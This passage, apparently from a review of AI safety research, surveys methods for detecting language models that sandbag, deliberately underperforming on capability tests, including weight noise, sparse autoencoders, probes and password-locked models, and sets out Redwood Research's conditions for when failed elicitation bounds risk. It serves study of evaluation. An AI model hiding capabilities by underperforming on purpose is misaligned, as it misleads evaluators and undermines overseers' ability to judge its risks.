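Taylor and colleagues tried two more internal methods after the game, when they already knew the answers. The first was adding random noise to a model's weights, which can disrupt whatever makes it underperform. The best noisy version scored 9% higher than the normal one on average on tests where the model was underperforming, and 4% higher on other tests, but the difference between these gains is too small to rely on. The second method used sparse autoencoders, the tool that Bohacek's team applied to gaps in benchmarks. Some features in the underperforming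 models looked suspicious, such as one related to giving incorrect information. But in the original public model, which was not underperforming, the most active feature during the tests was for refusing unethical requests, even though the model hadn't refused any.

*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) tested 20 models that would give hints about a secret word but never say it. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly there, lagging well behind two other ways of reading the models' activity.

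A negative result from a probe is weak evidence that a language model lacks some knowledge. A probe measures only the activity that a particular prompt produces, and knowledge stored in the weights may not be active at that moment. Deeb and Roger note that probes get low scores on models treated with one popular unlearning method, even though the right prompts can still extract the supposedly deleted information.

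In many of these studies, the researchers also have an advantage over a real evaluator because they know what is hidden. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tries to avoid this. Its method selects which parts of a locked model to alter by comparing the model's activity in two conditions, neither of which uses the password. As the paper points out, an evaluator who had the password wouldn't need the method.

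### When a failure does set a limit

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives three conditions that must hold before a model's failure after fine-tuning can count as a limit on its ability. Whatever holds the model back on the test must also hold it back on the training tasks. The training must penalise the model for doing worse than it could, and the penalty must change its behaviour.

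Fine-tuning can fail to bring out a capability for ordinary reasons. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, fine-tunes a model on five and tests it on the other five. If a problem affects only one of the test tasks, the training won't address it. The demonstrations may also come from people whose way of working doesn't suit the model. On one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so a model trained to imitate the experts might give up a strategy that worked better for it.

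A failed attempt most strongly suggests that a capability is absent when the same method, with the same effort, has recovered similar capabilities from other models. For example, if one demonstration restores a locked coding skill in another model, but hundreds of good demonstrations of a closely related skill barely help the model being tested, that model probably lacks the related skill. The failure is much weaker evidence if the evaluators only tried prompts or had no good demonstrations.

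The limit also applies only to people with no more skill and time than the evaluators. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors testing a model, who probably outnumber and have more skill than all the lone terrorists who might misuse it. If the contractors fail, those attackers probably will too. The same inference doesn't extend to everyone who works on open models, because that community will keep inventing better methods. A developer who keeps the weights secure can repeat the tests as methods improve and restrict the model if a new method succeeds. After publishing the weights, the developer can still repeat the tests but can't recall the copies.
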